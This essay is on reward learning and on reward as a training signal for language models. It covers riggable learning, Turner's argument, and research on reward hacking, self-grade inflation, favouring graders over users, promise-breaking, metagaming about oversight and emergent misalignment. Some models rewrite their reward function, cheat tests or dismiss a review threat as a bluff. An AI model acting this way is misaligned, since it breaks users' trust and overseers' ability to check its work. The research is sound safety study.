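After a hundred evenings, the robot's log would have one column describing the kitchen and another recording whether the owner pressed the button. A third column, for whether the owner was satisfied, would be blank on every line. If the owner pressed the button on 80 evenings, the log fits an owner who was satisfied on those evenings and presses only when satisfied. It also fits an owner who was satisfied on the other 20 and presses only to be polite about bad work. A longer log would not show which explanation is right, because the third column would still be blank.

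In a monitored decision process, the robot sometimes sees the true reward, so it can fill in part of that column. It can do so only because the designer has assumed a likelihood, namely that the monitor never reports a false reward.

Researchers can also look for data outside the model. Knox and colleagues could compare partial return with regret because they had told their 50 participants what every outcome in the game was worth. A designer could take a likelihood from such experiments and build it into a robot, but would also have to assume that people judge what happens in their own kitchens the same way they judge a delivery game with dollar amounts attached.

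Everitt and colleagues mention the common assumption that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of the intended task. They note that this assumption does not cover feedback the agent has tampered with, because such feedback need not look like rational behaviour.

### Learning that the agent can steer

A likelihood can also be wrong in a way that lets the agent choose what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues describe a child who will choose whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker would give the child a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor would give a reward of 1, each judged by its own reward function.

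Suppose the parents agree, but the child doesn't know what they agree on. Either parent will then reveal the same fact. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *uninfluenceable*. In general, the probability it gives to a reward function $R$ after a history $h$ has the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. The world determines which reward function is right, and the agent's actions matter only because they help it find out what the world is like.

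Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. This process is *riggable*, which means that the agent's policy affects which reward function it should expect to end up with. The child will ask the mother even if asking her reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is still more than the 1 from asking the father.

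A process can be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but the choice still decides the career whenever the parents disagree. Or suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the goals, so that it has to lose instead. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program presses the switch, because losing is much easier than winning.

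Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid with two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. One agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, it counted "doctor" and "banker" as equally likely to be right. It therefore avoided the parents and went straight for the money, which scored 4.9 by its own calculation. Under the "doctor" reward function, which it knew it would have been given if it had asked, it scored -0.1. Another agent knew that the mother would say "banker" but walked over to ask her anyway, because its rule counted only answers it had heard.

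Armstrong and colleagues write that when the child knows both parents' answers in advance, asking is "not really a learning process at all". They are clearly right about that case, since the child could have predicted whatever it hears. The claim is less convincing when the child doesn't know the answers. A child who asks the father then learns what he thinks, just as a student learns from one teacher after turning down another. The mistake is to treat the father's opinion as settling which career is right, when the mother's would have settled it differently. So an agent can learn from a process it can steer, but what it learns is different from what it goes on to pursue.

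A learning process can also get the reward wrong when the robot can't steer it. A robot that firmly believes its owner always takes the worst action could have an uninfluenceable process, learning from facts it can't change, and still get every preference backwards.

The requirement is hardest to apply when the person has no settled preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change what people say they value. If an owner has never thought about the pan until the robot asks, the way it asks may help create the answer. The designer could have the robot learn the answer the owner would give to a standard question, but would then have to choose that question.

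Armstrong and colleagues also admit that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence what was written. If they tell it instead to maximise whatever reward is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself, but the owner also has an hour to change their mind, which the first instruction doesn't allow.

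## Reward as a training signal, and how language models treat it

Reward can also change an agent that learns nothing about where the reward came from or what anyone meant by it. If we interpret reward as a training signal, its function is to change the agent in this way, and what the agent ends up wanting is a separate question.

### What one update does

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods. Suppose the kitchen robot learns this way and can scrub, idle or press its own button. It has a score $x_i$ for each action $i$, and chooses that action with probability

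$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

When the robot takes action $a$ and gets reward $r$, the training program changes every score by

$$\Delta x_i = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[i=a] - \pi(i)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $b$ is a baseline, usually a running average of recent rewards. The term $\mathbb{1}[i=a]$ is 1 for the action the robot took and 0 for the others.

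With $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, one point has these effects:

| Action | Probability before | After a point for scrubbing | After a point for pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 50% | 62.0% | 49.3% |
| Idle | 49% | 37.0% | 48.6% |
| Press the button | 1% | 0.96% | 2.1% |

The reward appears only in the factor $(r - b)$. If scrubbing had earned 2 points, every score would have moved three times as far, and if it had earned 0.5, none would have moved. The robot doesn't have to observe the point or have any concept of it. Rewarding scrubbing makes pressing the button slightly less likely, even though pressing it would also have earned a point.

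The textbook account still describes something real. If we average over the actions the robot might take, the expected change in each score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x_i] = \alpha\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_j \pi(j)\,r(j)$$

so the training program is climbing towards higher expected reward. But this is a fact about the program that changes the robot, and the robot itself may have no such aim.

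### Turner's two claims

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. Turner later added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods like the one above.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the shop is nearby" or "these friends are fun". Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was already having them. Turner suggests that a young agent is no more likely to start out thinking "I should put trash away because this brings reward" than an agent working in a blue room is to start out thinking "I should put trash away because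 this keeps the walls blue".

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that if this held for people, a sufficiently rewarding drug could drive anyone to cross the world for it. But people who never try the drug never have the habit of taking it strengthened. By the time an agent understands what its reward button does, Turner expects it to care about other things and to see that pressing the button would make it care about them less. This suggests keeping the button out of the agent's reach until then. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope adds that such an agent might still seize the button from its owner to stop anyone from changing its values.

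Human preferences don't fully support this view. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza that gave them no pleasure. Turner therefore expects trained agents to care somewhat about reward, but not primarily.

The essay also claims that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because its job is to change the agent, not to record how good things are. Turner's best evidence is reward shaping. In the kitchen example, a shaped reward function gave the robot −4 for finishing its work, but the best policy was still to finish. The −4 does not express how much the owner likes a clean kitchen. However, this only refutes the idea that each number rates its own step. By Abel and Ho's standard, the shaped function expresses the same preferences as the original, because it orders behaviour the same way. An owner can still use a reward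 function to record preferences, but can't conclude from the function that the trained robot shares them.

### How far the argument reaches

It is debatable how many people held the view Turner attacks. The essay quotes a well-known survey that describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises reinforcement, and Turner reports having believed something similar while writing a doctorate on the subject. But such a description can define a problem for an algorithm without predicting what goals a trained network will learn. Turner also credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the point that training can use reward to optimise an agent that does not itself optimise for reward. One commenter agreed that trained policies are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything" but doubted the particular departures Turner described.

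A more substantial objection concerns agents that plan. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* that such an agent usually judges plans by a learned value function, which training keeps reshaping to predict reward better. If this continues long enough, the agent may come to favour any plan that would earn reward, including forcing people to give good feedback. If it stops early, the agent keeps whatever mistaken goals it had at that point. Byrnes also gives an example that supports Turner, because it suggests that even a planning agent may reject reward it can foresee. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, because their learned values rate drinking as bad even though it would be rewarding. They resemble Hibbard's person who refuses methamphetamine.

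Turner also mentions in passing a difficulty with training one agent on different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Each task strengthens the skills it requires, but both could strengthen a habit of working out what earns reward. Language models learn from a very wide range of tasks. They have also been trained on a lot of text about rewards and grading before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen from the start. In 2022 Turner had not yet analysed this case.

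### Models that know what the user wanted

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the reward comes from a *grader*, such as a program that runs tests or another model that judges the answer. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score in a way that the task's designers did not want. In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. In well under 1% of trials, the model went on to rewrite its own reward function.

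A year later, this behaviour appeared in ordinary tests. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports on tests of models on programming and AI research tasks. An early version of OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring function. On one task it eventually hacked in every run.

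METR also asked o3 whether its plans followed the user's intention. For one plan to get a high score by cheating, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted, so it did not always distinguish the score from the user's intention. Even when it made this distinction, it still cheated.

Asking for honest work didn't help either. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference is three runs and could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 runs, though METR suspects the model could tell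 the story was contrived.

People who did METR's tasks had a cash incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. These people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

METR points out that its scores never reach the model as reward. An agent that wanted reward and knew this would have gained nothing by cheating. METR concludes that o3 had learned to cheat during training and kept doing so on similar tasks, which is what we would expect on the training reading. But a model that wanted reward and thought it was still in training might also have cheated.

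The problem persists in newer models. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

### Inflated grades without a wish for reward

Africa and Ting, whose models graded their own work, used an update much like the robot's, with a running average as the baseline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and summarising news stories in one sentence. For comparison, they also trained models whose reward came from an outside measure of accuracy instead of their own grades.

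When Llama graded its own summaries and those grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside scoring. Grades for film reviews were inflated much less than those for summaries, by about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating their grades sooner when a task is ambiguous and honest work is rewarded less reliably. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

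The update explains these results without assuming that either model wanted reward. Whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, the program made both the grade and the summary it had just written more likely. High grades therefore became more common, but the summaries were under no pressure to improve because their quality did not affect the reward. Neither model needed to work out that its grades controlled its reward. To show that a model is aiming at reward, researchers need to change what it believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

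### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with models from OpenAI and others in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As with the kitchen robot's log, ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking while the grader rewards what the user wants.

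The researchers couldn't just state a conflict in the prompt, because some models recognised it as a test and chose the answer that they thought would look good. So they trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that favours one harmless style of code and users who favour another. For a second copy, the preferences were swapped. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses a given style, which its grader favours, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses that style, which its grader disfavours, then

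$$\text{gap} = R_1 - R_2$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader over the users.

The documents have to include an opposing party because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only about its grader's preferences might change style because it inferred that users shared them.

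To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to infer from each model's gaps whom it had been trained to please. This worked well for the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's leanings.

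They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from a training run before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's advantage over every other party grew as training went on. The gaps between users, leadership and European law changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

In the most striking test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

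| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts a broken promise as a failure even if the task gets done. It then broke the promise after reasoning that its work was probably graded by tests.

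Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On short programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a copy trained this way. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the gpt-oss copy had apparently learned something more general than those cheats.

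This is strong evidence that a trained model can represent its grader and act on that representation, and that more training can make it do both more. But the evidence comes from one run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks, and the documents may have had unintended effects on the models. It also doesn't show that reward was o3's main goal. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, while Turner's claim is only about valuing approval for its own sake. Still, the rise fits Turner's remark about broad training, since knowing what graders like is useful on almost every task.

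### Thoughts about grading

Researchers can also look for reward in a model's reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya on metagaming, their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased during o3's training, both on tests of alignment and on difficult engineering problems. It also rose on a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

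Training between the late version and the released o3 had mixed effects. On a test in which the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On a test in which a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't tell whether the improvement on the first test means the model had better motives or had just stopped writing such thoughts down. Metagaming was rare in actual use, appearing in around 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

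*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reduces the conflict to a choice between two kinds of number, one that the prompt tells the model to give and one that a hint about the grading favours. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early and released versions did. It sometimes did so even after reading that following the hint would be misaligned and that people would review its reasoning. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

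Readers disagreed about what this meant. One reader thought only a model interested in immediate reward would cheat so openly, since a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid giving itself away. The reply was that the model had not yet had any safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from cheating openly. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts even show metagaming.

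A model's internal activity can provide evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting what the model writes. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes Anthropic's use of a tool that translates this activity into text. On coding tasks where the grader seemed easy to exploit, signs that the model was aware of a grader increased during training and were far more common than a monitor reading the model's reasoning would suggest. Anthropic made these measurements on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

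Anthropic then suppressed this internal activity. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or say it was following instructions. Its reward on those tasks also fell. The thoughts about grading therefore had some effect on the model's behaviour, though much more on how it presented its work than on the solutions themselves. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

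The same signs were much weaker in ordinary use of the model within Anthropic. When the company rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common, but awareness of the grader fell only modestly. So some of the habits the model had learned didn't depend on thinking about a grader at that moment, much as Turner would expect.

### Whether an explanation changes the lesson

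What people say about a reward could matter a great deal if reward is a training signal, because it strengthens whatever the agent was doing when the reward arrived. It shouldn't matter if reward is only a number to collect. Suppose the owner says, "Tonight we're playing a game, so hide the pans in the oven," and gives the robot a point for hiding them. The point probably strengthens the robot's tendency to do as the owner asks. If the owner had asked for clean pans, a point for hiding them would instead strengthen its tendency to deceive the owner.

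In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with known weaknesses, taken from the company's own training system. The models learned of the weaknesses from their prompts or from invented documents. Those that learned to hack the tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, reduced this effect.

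The update suggests one reason this might work. The score of the action taken changes in proportion to $1 - \pi(a)$, so a reward has little effect on an action that was already very likely. With the numbers used for the robot, a reward of one point raises an action's score by 0.495 if its probability was 1%, but by only 0.05 if it was 90%. A prompt that invites hacking makes hacking likely from the start, so the reward changes less. In a separate study of inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that prompts which elicit a behaviour more strongly tend to inoculate better against it, but the relationship was noisy, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

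Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the 2025 experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. All four learned to hack when their prompts described the hacks, even though the prompts also included instructions not to use them. The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. In one run, a version of Olmo-7B that had learned about the hacks from documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but its average across all the misconduct tests was 12.8%. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misconduct before any reinforcement learning, so reward can't fully explain those models' misconduct.

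Golechha and colleagues also compared six versions of the prompt, which ranged from asking the model to hack to telling it that hacking is misaligned. Olmo-7B learned to hack with every version, and fastest when asked to. But on the two tests that had shown the most misconduct, the rates were highest with the inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict. The study covered only one small model with one training setting, so it doesn't overturn the original finding, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or on how developers train it.

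### Rules learned before the reward

Developers could also explain what they want before reinforcement learning begins. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught gpt-oss-20b written rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking them. In one experiment, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while a separate penalty kept it refusing the same requests in plain language.

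The original model, which had not learned the extra rules, went from giving harmful answers to 8% of the rewritten requests to 82% in 60 steps of training. Models that had learned the rules reached 60% after 60 steps, and after 120 steps they gave about as high a share of harmful answers as the original model. Continuing to reward the rules on some of the other prompts held the share to 65%. In the coding experiment, models that had learned never to game an evaluation also learned to hack, but they still hacked less than the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training.

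The rules had a clearer effect on how the models reasoned. When the models gave harmful answers, they first argued 92% of the time that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues also varied the reasons for the rules. Some models learned only the rules, others learned that the rules were binding because their constitution set them, and others learned that the rules served American interests. The reasons made little difference to how well the rules held up.

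A commenter on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* noticed similar reasoning in o3, which often found a way to interpret misconduct as what the developers had wanted. The commenter wondered whether o3 was in effect inoculating itself, since it didn't develop the broadly villainous character seen in some other experiments. If so, what a reward teaches may depend on the explanation the model gives itself, regardless of what its developers wrote.

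The timing of an explanation may matter too. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which documents describing hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack. In Anthropic's successful experiment, the permission was in the prompt while the model was earning the reward. Reminding a model of the rules afterwards seems to do little. When Khursheed and colleagues did this with models that had learned to break the rules, the rate of harmful answers remained well above its starting level.
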